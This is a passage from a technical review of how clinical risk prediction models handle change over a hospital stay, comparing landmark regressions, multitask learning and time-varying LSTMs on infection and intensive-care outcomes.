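More accurate models were often not more stable. For predicting dangerously low blood sugar, Qwen3-32B, a general language model not trained on the task, had an AUROC of 0.773, close to the best result of 0.792. But its predictions were much less stable, with a stability score of 11.7 against less than 0.03 for the other models. These results are for a 2025 model and may not hold for newer ones. For high potassium, the predictions of a GPT-2 version that first forecasts the patient's next measurements flipped 0.31 times per patient on average, compared with 1.71 times for the ordinary version. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.784 against 0.812.

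The stability score has to be read together with accuracy, since a model that gives every patient the same unchanging risk would have a perfect score of zero. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also penalises a sudden rise in risk when the patient has actually deteriorated, and that scores tend to be worse in datasets with frequent measurements. If a hospital measures patients less often late in the stay, the model could therefore appear more stable on those days without having changed.

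Smoothing the scores dampens sudden changes in risk, and this effect grows with the length of the stay. Wiens and colleagues report each day's risk as the average of that day's estimate and all earlier ones. Suppose a patient's daily estimate is 2% until it jumps to 20%. If the jump comes on day 2, the reported risk that day is 11%, but if it comes on day 10, the reported risk is only 3.8%. A model with separate weights for different periods has the opposite weakness, because its score can jump when the patient passes from one period to the next, even if no measurement has changed.

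### A procedure for testing a model

The following steps test a model for temporal shift over the stay:

1. Choose the prediction times and an outcome with a fixed horizon, such as infection within the next three days, and decide how to treat patients who die or go home within it.
2. At each time, include every patient still at risk. Exclude patients only on the basis of facts known by then, and fill gaps only with earlier measurements.
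3. Keep all of a patient's stays on one side of the split between training and test data, and if possible test on a later calendar period.
4. Group the days into a few periods, and report the number of patients, the number of events and the outcome rate in each.
5. For each period, report the AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and the precision, recall and number of alarms at the intended threshold.
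6. On the same patients in each period, compare the fixed model with one that adds the day of stay as an input and one whose weights also vary with the day. If adding the day is enough to close the gap, the baseline risk has probably changed. If only the varying weights help, the relation between the predictors and the outcome has probably changed.
7. Calculate confidence intervals for the differences between models by redrawing whole patients, using the same redrawn samples for every model.
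8. Repeat the comparison on patients who stayed into the last period, following them from their first day. This shows how accuracy changes when the patients stay the same, though it can't estimate accuracy for new admissions.
9. Check how often scores cross the threshold and cross back, especially where the model switches from one set of weights to another.

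## Do statistical models that change with the day of stay predict better?

Overall, statistical models whose weights change with the day of stay have predicted hospital infections about as well as models with constant weights, and perhaps slightly better for patients with long stays. The evidence comes mainly from two hospitals. An American study of *C. difficile* compared changing weights with constant ones, while Belgian studies of catheter infections compared several models that all took the day into account.

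### How landmarking works

Most of the models in the Belgian studies use landmarking, which van Houwelingen (2007) advocated in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis* as a simple way to update survival predictions during follow-up. At each landmark, the analyst takes the patients still at risk, with their latest predictor values, and records whether the outcome occurs within a fixed horizon, such as seven days. A survival model fitted this way ignores anything after the horizon. The analyst then fits either a separate model at each landmark or one supermodel to the stacked rows from all landmarks.

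Gao and colleagues illustrate the stacked table with invented patients who have central venous catheters. These rows show two of them, one who develops a bloodstream infection on day 9 and one who dies on day 1:

| Patient | Landmark day | C-reactive protein (mg/L) | Infection within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected on day 9 | 0 | 86.1 | No |
| Infected on day 9 | 2 | 87.5 | No |
| Infected on day 9 | 3 | 51.2 | Yes |
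| Infected on day 9 | 9 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Died on day 1 | 0 | 90.1 | No |
| Died on day 1 | 1 | 131.4 | No |

The infected patient has ten rows, one for each day from 0 to 9. The outcome changes from "no" to "yes" on day 3, when the infection first falls within the next seven days. The patient who dies has only two rows. Rows from the same patient are related, but van Houwelingen fits the supermodel with a "pseudo" likelihood that treats them as independent, so the analyst then has to correct the standard errors for the repetition.

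In a logistic supermodel, the predicted risk on landmark day s is

log-odds = β₀ + γ₁(s/30) + γ₂(s/30)² + β(s) · Z(s)

where Z(s) contains the patient's current predictor values. The γ terms let the baseline risk change smoothly over the stay, and β(s) lets the weights change too.

The supermodel that Gao and colleagues fitted to real patients had a changing baseline and one changing weight, for being in intensive care. For a patient outside intensive care, the odds of infection within a week were about 1.7 times as high on day 12 as on day 0, with the other predictors unchanged. Being in intensive care multiplied the odds by different amounts over the stay:

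| Landmark day | Odds ratio for being in intensive care |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 3.5 |

These figures follow from the published weights. The fall over the first 12 days is based on many patients, but the late rise is doubtful because few patients were left by then, and a quadratic curve that falls and levels off has to rise again. The other 20 predictors had constant weights. The strongest of these was intravenous feeding, which multiplied the odds by 4.4 whatever the day of stay.

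### Changing weights without changing biology

Survival analysts have an older way to handle predictors that change, which is to put the current value into a Cox regression. The event rate at time t is then

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β(t) × X(t))

where h₀(t) is the baseline rate, X(t) is the predictor's value at that moment and β(t) is its weight, which may also change. Wiens and colleagues point out that analysts often have to specify how β(t) varies, and that the methods that avoid this can be slow with large numbers of predictors. The equation also describes the rate at time t given the value at time t, so predicting next week's risk requires next week's values.

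A landmark model avoids this by using only the value at the landmark. Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, show that this usually shrinks the estimated effect. Consider a yes-or-no predictor that patients can gain but not lose, such as a heart transplant. Some patients without a transplant at the landmark get one later, so the two groups become more alike. If the true hazard ratio is e^β, and a share π of the surviving patients who lacked the transplant at the landmark have it by time t, the landmark hazard ratio at time t is

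e^β / (1 + (e^β − 1)π)

For example, a true ratio of 2.7 appears as 1.5 once half of the comparison group has switched.

In one of their simulations, the true weight was 1 throughout. The Cox model with current values recovered it, while the landmark models estimated about 0.50 at year 2 and 0.48 at year 10. When follow-up ended at a random time between 7.5 and 12.5 years, the landmark estimate rose from 0.56 at year 2 to 0.81 at year 10, although the true weight was still 1. The estimate rose because later landmarks had less follow-up, which left fewer patients time to switch. A fixed seven-day horizon removes this cause, but landmark weights would still change if patients switched more often early in the stay than later. A changing weight can therefore improve prediction without showing that the risk factor has become more or less harmful.

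### Joint models

A joint model describes a patient's biomarker and the event together. It fits a curve to each patient's measurements, usually with a personal starting level and slope, and relates the event rate to that curve. This smooths out measurement error and can predict where the biomarker is heading. The weight linking the curve to the event is usually constant, so a joint model gives a fixed model better inputs but does not change its weights.

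*Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013) found that joint models generally predicted better than landmark models in simulations and in data on heart valve patients. But a joint model requires a separate curve for each biomarker, and the calculation has to average over all the levels and slopes a patient might have. *Landmarking 2.0* (2021) describes joint models as efficient when well specified but computationally demanding, and develops a method meant to improve on landmarking without this averaging.

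The amount of computation is a serious obstacle with hospital records. In the Belgian data, 20 of the 21 predictors changed over the stay, so a personal level and slope for each would mean 40 quantities per patient. *FastJM* (2026) presents newer software that reduces the computing time for some types of joint model and also combines joint modelling with landmarks. But it notes that linking the event rate to the current value of a biomarker, a common choice, generally takes much more computation.

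### Six sets of weights for *C. difficile* infection

Wiens and colleagues used 49,006 admissions to a large American hospital to test whether a model's weights should change during the stay. They trained their models on one year of admissions and tested them on the next, so any advantage also had to hold despite changes between the years. They divided the stay into six periods with similar numbers of training rows: day 1, day 2, day 3, days 4 to 5, days 6 to 9, and day 10 onwards.

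Their method is a form of multitask learning, in which a model learns several related tasks together. Here, each task is to predict infection from the days in one period. The method copies each patient-day's 905 predictors into two places in a much longer list. One place is common to all days and the other belongs to the period in which the day falls. The places for the other five periods contain zeros. Ordinary logistic regression on this list then estimates a shared set of weights, θ₀, and a set of adjustments for each period, θⱼ. The weights that apply in period j are

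θ₀ + θⱼ

The fitting procedure adds a penalty on large weights to the prediction error:

½(‖θ₀‖² + ‖θ₁‖² + … + ‖θ₆‖²) + C × prediction error

The constant C sets how much the data count against the penalty. A short calculation shows why this encourages sharing. If a predictor has the weights w₁ to w₆ in the six periods, the smallest possible value of the sum inside the brackets is

Σwⱼ² − (Σwⱼ)²/7

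The penalty is 6w²/7 for a predictor with the same weight w in all six periods, compared with 6w² for six separate models. It is also 6w²/7 for a predictor with weight w in a single period, only slightly less than the w² for separate models. A weight therefore moves far from the shared value only when the data strongly support it.

Wiens and colleagues compared this joint model with a pooled model and six independent models. On all 24,399 test admissions, 242 of which involved an infection, the joint model had an AUROC of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84), no better than the pooled model and barely better than the independent ones. Its AUPRC was 0.04, against 0.01 for chance. Flagging the tenth of patients with the highest scores identified 103 of the 242 infected patients, along with 2,337 patients who never tested positive. The model flagged about half of the 103 at least seven days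 before their positive test.

The joint model did better than the pooled one among patients with longer stays, but the difference, though consistent, was small and not statistically significant. Only about 5,000 test admissions lasted more than ten days before infection or discharge, and few of those patients became infected. The independent models had a slight lead after 15 days, which Wiens and colleagues suggest may mean that the joint model smooths the weights too strongly. Its penalty ignores the order of the periods, so it pulls the weights for day 1 and day 10 together as strongly as those for day 1 and day 2. They suggest that penalising only the differences between successive periods might help.

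Averaging each day's estimate with all the earlier ones probably also hid some of the benefit. On day 12, only three of the 12 estimates come from the weights for day 10 onwards, so even if those weights were much better than the pooled ones, they would have a modest effect on the score.

The weights themselves did change. These were the three largest positive weights in each period:

| Days of stay | Largest | Next largest | Third |
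|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4–5 | *C. difficile* in the past year | Any earlier *C. difficile* | Being on a particular medical ward |
| 6–9 | Pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid | *C. difficile* in the past year | Being on that ward |
| 10 onwards | Being on that ward | *C. difficile* in the past year | High temperature |

This fits their hypothesis that a patient's history matters less as the stay goes on, while the current surroundings matter more. The importance of a recent *C. difficile* infection declined, but it still had one of the two largest weights in every period. Pantoprazole's brief rise to the top is harder to interpret. Many predictors are correlated, so fitting can shift weight between them with little effect on the predictions, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the weights.

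### Catheter infections over 31 days

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, tested more ways of including time, but with only 21 predictors. They used the 30,862 Leuven catheter episodes, from 2012 and 2013, and updated the predicted seven-day infection risk at each of the 31 daily landmarks. Of the 970 infections, 404 came in the first seven days. They randomly split the admissions 100 times, each time using two thirds for training and one third for testing. Because the splits were random, the results don't show how the models would perform in a later year.

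They fitted five kinds of landmark supermodel:

- Logistic regression predicts infection or no infection.
- Multinomial regression also predicts death and discharge as separate outcomes.
- Cox regression predicts the time to infection, and treats patients who die or leave as lost to follow-up.
- Cause-specific regression fits a Cox model for each type of event and combines them.
- Fine–Gray regression models the share of patients who have had an infection by each time.

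Apart from the Cox model, the supermodels had very similar accuracy. Their AUROCs peaked between 0.741 and 0.747 on day 5, declined slightly until day 16, and then fell sharply. Cause-specific regression was slightly ahead for the first three days, multinomial regression from day 4 to day 13, and logistic and Fine–Gray regression from then until day 20. These differences are too small to justify switching between types of model during the stay.

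The separate Fine–Gray models fell behind from day 10, and the study's preprint shows that they soon became harder to fit. The fitting procedure failed to converge in one of the 100 splits on day 14, in 12 to 17 splits on each of days 16 to 20, and in nearly all splits from day 21.

The team also tried multitask learning with 31 tasks, one for each day. Unlike the *C. difficile* model, it penalised the differences between the weights of neighbouring days, which is similar to the change that Wiens and colleagues had proposed:

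prediction error + λ × Σ ‖wₛ − wₛ₊₁‖²

where wₛ contains the weights for day s and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. This allowed all 21 weights to change gradually, whereas the supermodels allowed only the intensive care weight to change. It did better than the Cox supermodel and the separate Fine–Gray models, but no better than the other supermodels. If many predictors had large, smooth changes in their effects, we would expect multitask learning to have an advantage here. The result suggests that such changes were small, or that 970 infections were too few to estimate them.

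The supermodels were still miscalibrated, with calibration slopes above 1 before day 7 and below 1 later in the stay, so the differences in predicted risk between patients were too small early on and too large later. The cause-specific supermodel, for example, underestimated risks between 2% and 7% at early landmarks and overestimated risks above 5% at later ones. This pattern would appear if the predictors as a group lost some of their influence during the stay while the model kept their weights constant. Gao and colleagues suggest finding better ways to choose which weights can change, or shrinking the weights by different amounts on different days.

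The team found no improvement from adding each predictor's two previous values and its change since the previous landmark.

### Why ignoring discharge spoils a Cox model

Most patients with a catheter leave hospital or have it removed before they can develop an infection. In Leuven, this happened within seven days in 63% of episodes, and patients died or began palliative care in another 3%. A standard Cox model treats these patients as lost to follow-up and assumes that they would have developed infections at the same rate as similar patients who stayed.

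Suppose each day 0.3% of the patients still at risk develop an infection and 15% leave. After seven days, 31% are still there and 1.3% have had an infection, which is close to the figures in Leuven. The Cox approach uses the daily infection rate but ignores the departures, so it gives a risk of 1 − 0.997⁷ = 2.1%, or 21 infections per 1,000 patients when only 13 occur.

The Cox model also ranks patients less accurately. If two patients have the same daily infection rate, but one has a 40% chance of leaving each day and the other a 5% chance, their seven-day infection risks are about 0.7% and 1.8%, while the Cox model gives both 2.1%.

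The table compares Leuven models that made one prediction when the catheter episode began. It includes two survival forests that Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested on the same data in a companion paper, *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*. A survival forest is a random forest that predicts the time to an event by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

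| Model | Patients who leave or die | AUROC | Predicted infections for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | Lost to follow-up | 0.649 | 1.66 |
| Cause-specific regression | Modelled as separate events | 0.715 | 0.97 |
| Fine–Gray regression | Kept in the comparison group | 0.705 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression | Counted as not infected | 0.706 | 0.99 |
| Survival forest | Lost to follow-up | 0.729 | 1.44 |
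| Survival forest | Kept until day 7 without infection | 0.742 | 1.00 |

The Cox and cause-specific regressions had the same weights for infection. They differ in how they turn these weights into a risk. Cause-specific regression multiplies the infection rate at each moment by the probability that the patient is still there without an event, and adds up the results:

risk of infection = Σ (infection rate at t) × (probability of no event before t)

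Accounting for departures in this way raised the AUROC by 0.066 and removed nearly all of the overestimation. Logistic regression doesn't require this step, because a patient who goes home without an infection counts as a "no".

The Fine–Gray approach takes more work in a supermodel. *Landmark Proportional Subdistribution Hazards Models for Dynamic Prediction of Cumulative Incidence Functions* (2019) builds each landmark's table from patients who have had no event of any kind by then. Patients who die or leave after the landmark stay in the comparison group until the horizon, so the analyst has to prepare each landmark's rows before stacking them.

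The error from ignoring departures, as the Cox model does, depends on the day of the stay. Among forests that updated their predictions daily, the one that treated departures as lost to follow-up predicted 1.58 infections for each one observed when predicting on day 0, and 1.35 when predicting on day 5. The Cox supermodel's AUROC was clearly below those of all the other models only up to day 7. This is probably because the patients who remain are less likely to leave in the coming week, so ignoring departures matters less. The calibration error of a model that ignores competing events can therefore change over the stay even if the daily infection rate doesn't.

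### Random forests with the day as an input

Albu and colleagues also gave their daily forests the landmark day as an input, so the trees could learn effects that change with the day. Forests trained on day 0 alone had AUROCs of about 0.74 at the start of the episode, except for the survival forest that ignored departures. The daily forests reached about 0.77 on day 5 and declined afterwards.

On day 5, the best forest had an AUROC of 0.775, against 0.747 for the best regression. Better handling of time probably explains little of this 0.028 gap. Forests trained only on day 0 already beat the regressions by up to 0.021 (0.742 against 0.721), and the day of stay could not have affected that result. Forests can capture curved relationships and combinations of predictors, which could explain most of their lead on every day.

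Adding later days to the training data improved the predictions for day 0. The daily forests, apart from the one that ignored departures, had AUROCs of 0.744 to 0.752 on day 0, compared with 0.735 to 0.742 for the forests trained on day 0 alone. The extra rows seem to have helped more than they hurt, at least when the day was also an input to the model. Calibration was slightly worse, however, since the daily forests predicted 6% to 9% too many infections on day 0.

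### How would a model from day 0 do on day 10?

Neither Leuven paper tested its static models after day 0. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on a static model throughout a stay, because both the baseline risk and the effects of predictors may change. Their evidence is that the accuracy of the daily models varied between landmarks, and that the separate Fine–Gray models varied over the first five days, before too few patients remained. Changes in which patients remain could cause the same variation, even if a static model's weights stayed correct.

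Three comparisons are therefore missing for catheter infections:

- keeping the prediction from day 0 for the rest of the stay
- using the weights from day 0 with each day's new measurements
- fitting a pooled model to all days without giving it the day

Every daily model in both papers either used the landmark day as an input or had separate weights for each day, so we can't tell from these studies how much accuracy the day adds. This is the most important gap for deciding whether a model needs to change with the stay.

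In *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested static models at later visits, though over years instead of days. They fitted a model to patients' first visits and compared it with landmark models, which learned from all visits. One dataset covered 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease until kidney failure or death. The other covered about 3,800 kidney transplant patients from six months after surgery until the transplant failed or they died.

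In the kidney disease data, the landmark model predicted at least as well as the static one at enrolment and three, five and ten years later, but its advantage was small. The advantage was much larger in the transplant data. Yao and colleagues attribute this difference to the point from which time is measured. Enrolment in a study is an arbitrary moment in a long illness, so the time since then means little, whereas the time since a transplant has a clear medical meaning and the group still at risk changes more over that time. Hospital admission is probably closer to a transplant in this respect, but patients arrive at different stages of their illness, so the day of stay may be a poor guide to the stage they have reached.

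They therefore also let the weights depend on a measure of kidney function instead of time. For each new patient, the method fits a regression that gives most weight to training visits with similar kidney function. In the kidney disease data, this gave a lower Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) than both the static model and the time-based landmark model in every patient group tested. The improvement was largest in the mildest and most advanced disease, where a straight-line effect of kidney function is most likely to be wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting the assumed shape of one strong predictor's effect. In a hospital, an analyst could let the weights depend on days with a catheter, days on a ventilator or current severity, and compare the result with weights that depend on the day of stay.

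## Do neural networks need parameters that change over the stay?

Most neural networks for hospital records use the same parameters at every hour of the stay, whereas the *C. difficile* regression adjusted its weights from one period to the next. Oh and colleagues tested whether networks would also benefit from changing parameters, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Their best network outperformed an ordinary one on all three outcomes they studied. However, two of the test sets contained only a few dozen cases, and on the third, the ordinary network did almost as well when given a simple signal for the hour of the stay. Most later research has kept the parameters constant and supplied the time as an input.

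### How a recurrent network shares parameters

At each hour t, an LSTM takes in the new measurements xₜ and its own previous output hₜ₋₁, and updates an internal state C:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate for new content. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate to add. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates much as a logistic regression would:

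fₜ = σ(W[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The input gate, the candidate and a third gate that controls the output have similar formulas, each with its own W and b. The gates change every hour because the measurements do, but W and b stay the same. This is parameter sharing.

Sharing parameters across hours greatly reduces how many a network needs. With 76 inputs, as in the study by Oh and colleagues, and a state of 100 numbers, an LSTM has 4 × 100 × (100 + 76 + 1) = 70,800 parameters, plus a small final layer that turns the output into a risk. A separate set for each of 48 hours would need about 3.4 million. Sharing also means that every hour of every stay helps to fit the same parameters.

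An LSTM with fixed parameters can follow a relation that changes over the stay, but only indirectly. For example, if one element of its state grows by a fixed amount every hour, the gates can use that element as a clock and reduce the influence of blood pressure after the first day. The network has to learn both the clock and the response to it from the data, which may take many patients.

### Ways to relax the sharing

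The simplest remedy is to give the network the time as an input. Oh and colleagues gave one LSTM the hour of the stay as t/48. They gave another a time encoding, made up of the values at hour t of 24 sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Each hour has its own pattern of values, and neighbouring hours have similar patterns. W and b stay constant in both networks, but the gates can depend directly on the hour, so the effect of a measurement can change during the stay. Adding a plain day input to a logistic regression doesn't allow this.

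The shiftLSTM changes the parameters themselves at set times. It divides the T steps into K blocks of T/K steps and uses a different cell, meaning a complete set of W and b, for each block. With 48 hours and K = 2, one cell handles the first 24 hours and passes its state to a second cell, which handles the rest. K = 1 gives an ordinary LSTM, and K = 48 gives new parameters every hour. The parameters change abruptly between blocks, and their number grows in proportion to K.

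The mixLSTM replaces the jumps with a mixture. It also has K cells, but at each step it blends them into one:

Wₜ = λₜ⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ + λₜ⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾ + … + λₜ⁽ᴷ⁾W⁽ᴷ⁾

and it blends the b terms in the same way. The mixing coefficients λ are never negative and add up to 1 at each step (a convex mixture). The network learns them from the data along with the cells. Suppose a weight is 0.8 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second. If the first cell's coefficient falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at hour 24 and 0 at hour 48, the weight in use falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. With coefficients of only 0 and 1, a mixLSTM can reproduce any shiftLSTM with the same number of cells.

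A mixLSTM with two cells (mixLSTM-2) needs only twice the parameters of an LSTM of the same size, plus 96 mixing coefficients for 48 hours. But one coefficient per hour sets the blend for every weight, so all the weights change together. Letting one weight change on the first evening and another on the second would take more cells.

*HyperNetworks* (2016) introduced a further alternative, the HyperLSTM. At every step, a smaller recurrent network sets the main network's weights based on the current measurements and the main network's previous output. Two patients at the same hour can therefore have different weights, whereas a mixLSTM uses the same weights for every patient at a given hour.

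### A test with controlled shift

Oh and colleagues first used artificial data so that they could set how fast the relationship between inputs and output changed. Each artificial record has 30 steps and three measurements. A measurement is zero nine times out of ten, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 100. From step 11 onwards, the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs from the previous ten steps, with one set of weights for the ten steps and another for the three measurements.

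After every step, each weight changes by a random amount between −δ and δ, and the procedure rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. When δ is 0, the relation never changes. When δ is 0.3, a measurement with a weight of 0.33 could have any weight from 0.03 to 0.63 after one step, before rescaling.

With 1,000 training records, the error of the LSTM rose steadily as δ increased from 0 to 0.4, while the error of a shiftLSTM with a new cell at every step stayed about the same. The LSTM was better at δ = 0 and 0.1, where the benefit of sharing parameters outweighed the effect of small changes in the weights. The shiftLSTM was better at higher values. A mixLSTM with two cells had a lower error than the shiftLSTM at every δ, with one fifteenth of the parameters. It also had a lower error than the LSTM whenever the weights changed.

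The team then fixed δ at 0.3 and enlarged the training set, and the LSTM's error fell towards zero. The shared network could already represent the changing relation and needed only more data to learn it.

The artificial task's weights change at random from step to step, which makes it harder than predicting patient outcomes, where the influence of a risk factor probably changes more slowly. But its outputs contain no noise, so a network with enough examples can eventually get them exactly right. Whether a patient dies depends on much that the record doesn't contain, so a shared network would need far more cases to learn an equally large change.

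It is also unclear why two cells were enough. Blending two cells gives parameters along a straight line between them, while the true weights change in several directions. The network's state must have tracked some of this change, and the mixing coefficients may have helped mainly by indicating the current step. An LSTM with the step number as an input would have tested this, but the comparison on artificial data included only the LSTM, shiftLSTM and mixLSTM.

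### A test on intensive care records

The clinical test used adults in MIMIC-III with a single intensive care stay of at least 48 hours. The networks used hourly values of 17 measurements, such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness), to predict acute respiratory failure, shock and death in hospital. Oh and colleagues defined respiratory failure as the start of mechanical ventilation and shock as the first dose of a vasopressor. For these two outcomes, they excluded patients who had the event in the first 48 hours.

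Each network predicted a risk every hour, and the team flagged a patient if any of the 48 risks crossed the threshold. This is equivalent to scoring each patient by their highest risk. Every record has the same length, so this score avoids the usual bias from long stays. The table shows the AUROCs with 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Network | Respiratory failure (549 test stays) | Shock (786) | Death (3,236) |
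|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.57 (0.45–0.67) | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) | 0.80 (0.77–0.82) |
| Feed-forward network, hour as input | 0.58 (0.46–0.68) | 0.56 (0.47–0.64) | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) |
| LSTM | 0.47 (0.35–0.58) | 0.59 (0.49–0.69) | 0.80 (0.78–0.83) |
| LSTM, hour as input | 0.42 (0.30–0.54) | 0.62 (0.53–0.70) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |
| LSTM, time encoding | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) |
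| HyperLSTM | 0.57 (0.44–0.68) | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| shiftLSTM | 0.61 (0.49–0.70) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) |
| mixLSTM | 0.72 (0.62–0.80) | 0.67 (0.58–0.76) | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) |

The feed-forward network looks at one hour's values at a time and has no memory.

The largest gain was for respiratory failure, where AUROC rose from 0.47 with the LSTM to 0.72 with the mixLSTM, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. Only about 6% of these patients had the event, or about 33 in the test set. Much of the gain reflects the LSTM's poor performance, which was no better than chance and worse than the feed-forward network's. The mixLSTM beat the next best network, the shiftLSTM, by 0.11, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The mixLSTM's AUPRC of 0.15 was well above the 0.06 expected by chance, but its confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.27.

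The shock test set had about 47 cases, and the intervals of all eight networks overlap. Their AUPRCs were also similar, at 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.10 for the mixLSTM.

The death results are the most reliable, with about 430 cases. The mixLSTM raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83 and the AUPRC from 0.39 to 0.45. The LSTM with a time encoding reached 0.82 and 0.43 with constant parameters. Because these figures are rounded, the AUROC gap between the two models could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02. A confidence interval for the difference would be more informative, since both networks scored the same patients. Oh and colleagues say the differences are small and not all statistically significant.

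### Was it conditional shift?

Oh and colleagues also varied the number of cells in the shiftLSTM from 1 to 48. Performance on the clinical tasks improved as the networks shared parameters less across time, which they take as evidence of conditional shift. They recommend that researchers check for shift by comparing a mixLSTM with an LSTM. A fairer comparison would use an LSTM with a time encoding, since a plain LSTM may perform worse only because its inputs don't include the time.

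Some of the shift may also come from the design of the test. The team labelled every hour with the final outcome, as Wiens and colleagues did with days, so the time left before the event shrinks as the stay goes on. Measurements usually predict the next two hours better than the next two days, so the right weights would change as the event approached. A model that always predicted the next 12 hours might benefit less from changing weights.

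Excluding patients who have early events adds to the effect. A patient with a dangerously low oxygen level at hour 1 is in the data only if staff did not need to ventilate him for the next 47 hours. Low oxygen at hour 1 is therefore a much weaker warning in the data than on a real ward, while low oxygen at hour 48 is as strong a warning as usual. The relation between oxygen and ventilation changes over the 48 hours partly because of which patients are included. This applies to respiratory failure and shock, the two outcomes for which mixLSTM had its largest lead over the LSTM with a time encoding.

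The amount of training data did not have the effect the artificial test would suggest. To predict death, the team trained both networks on subsets of 250 to 11,000 of the 14,681 stays. The mixLSTM did better at every size, and the gap was smallest with the fewest stays. If the LSTM trailed only because data were scarce, we would expect the gap to close at the top of this range. It may close with hundreds of thousands of stays, or the smallest subsets may have been too small for either network to learn a relation that changes over the stay.

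The data also cover only 48 hours of a long stay, so the test can't show whether a network needs new parameters on day 10, and it excludes patients who left within two days. Oh and colleagues add that the influence of drugs might change more than that of their mostly physiological inputs. They also note that patients reach intensive care at different stages of their illness, so hour 1 is not the same point for everyone.

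### Which measurements gained and lost influence

The mixing coefficients of the two-cell mixLSTM changed smoothly over the 48 hours, even without a smoothness constraint. One cell dominated at the start and the other at the end. For respiratory failure and shock, the coefficient peaked early before the gradual change began. Adding a penalty on differences between successive hours made the coefficients smoother, but larger penalties worsened predictions of death.

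To see which measurements mattered at each hour, Oh and colleagues calculated the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input, a measure of how much the prediction would change if one measurement at one hour changed slightly. The share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed was a risk factor for all three outcomes and gained influence over time. Heart rate also gained influence for respiratory failure and shock. The gradients varied most in the first six hours, which they suggest may reflect treatment to stabilise new patients. Missing data could contribute, because there is no value to carry forward until staff take the first measurement.

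Gradients are weak evidence of importance because they describe only the effect of a small change around a patient's actual value. If the predicted risk climbs steeply until a patient takes 35 breaths a minute and then levels off, the gradient for a patient at 40 is close to zero, even though the fast breathing accounts for most of the risk. Gradients are also unsuited to yes-or-no inputs, which can't change by small amounts. The overall ranking added up each measurement's gradients over all hours before taking the absolute value. If a measurement raised risk on the first day and lowered it on the second, its gradients would partly cancel, although it would be the clearest example of a changing relation.

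The team therefore ran a second analysis, in which they shuffled one measurement between test patients in one 12-hour period, along with any other input almost perfectly correlated with it, and recorded how far the AUROC fell. For predicting death, respiratory rate mattered most at first, and temperature later became more important. For predicting respiratory failure, a component of the Glasgow Coma Scale mattered most at first, and respiratory rate mattered most later.

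This measures what the network loses without the information, so it is better evidence than the gradients, but the fall in AUROC can change even when the risk linked to a given value does not. For example, if more patients have a fever on the second day, temperature separates more patients, even if a given temperature carries the same risk. The figures for respiratory failure again depend on about 33 cases, and they come from a mixLSTM with two cells, although four had worked best for respiratory failure and shock.

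### Mixtures of experts

The closest successors to the mixLSTM are mixtures of experts, which have several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes to each prediction. In a mixLSTM, the hour determines those contributions. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (2026), a survey, argues that routing for time series has to respond to change over time, and that designs borrowed from image and language models often assume it need not.

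Few medical mixture-of-experts models assign experts to different parts of the stay. *Learning to Adapt Dynamic Clinical Event Sequences with Residual Mixture of Experts* (Lee and Hauskrecht, 2022) added expert recurrent networks to one shared network and raised the AUPRC by 4.1%, but the experts specialise in groups of patients. *LongMoE* (2026) assigns four of its eight experts to types of data in MIMIC-IV (clinical notes, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and demographics), and all types share the other four.

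*Dual Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Discrete-Time Survival Analysis* (2025) comes closer. It predicts the hazard, the risk of an event in period t for someone who has had none before, as

hazard in period t = Σ πₜ,ₗ × hₗ(z, eₜ)

where z summarises the patient, eₜ is a learned code for the period, hₗ is the prediction of expert l and πₜ,ₗ is its share. The router sees both the patient and the period, so the shares can differ between patients at the same time, which a mixLSTM does not allow. The model mixes the experts' predictions, whereas a mixLSTM mixes their parameters. It also concerns how risk changes with time ahead of a prediction, and a model of this kind would still have to take in new measurements to be useful on day 10.

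The workshop abstract *DynEHR* calls it "unreasonable" to use one model for both new arrivals and patients with above-average stays. It proposes meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task, and reports better results on MIMIC-III but gives no figures.

Giving each day its own model doesn't stop accuracy from falling. *Optimal intensive care outcome prediction over time using machine learning* built separate classifiers for each day in intensive care, including deep networks. The best AUROC was 0.895, from a deep network on day 2 that also used the first day's values. From day 3 every method lost accuracy, although including information on trends reduced the loss. A harder mix of remaining patients and smaller training sets are more likely causes than out-of-date weights, which can't explain the decline because each day had its own model.

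### Networks that take time as an input

Many newer models are transformers, which take in a whole sequence of events at once and calculate, for each event, how much weight to give the others. A transformer also applies the same parameters at every position, so it needs a signal for order or time. Developers often pretrain such a model on millions of records, for example to predict the next event, and then reuse it for many tasks.

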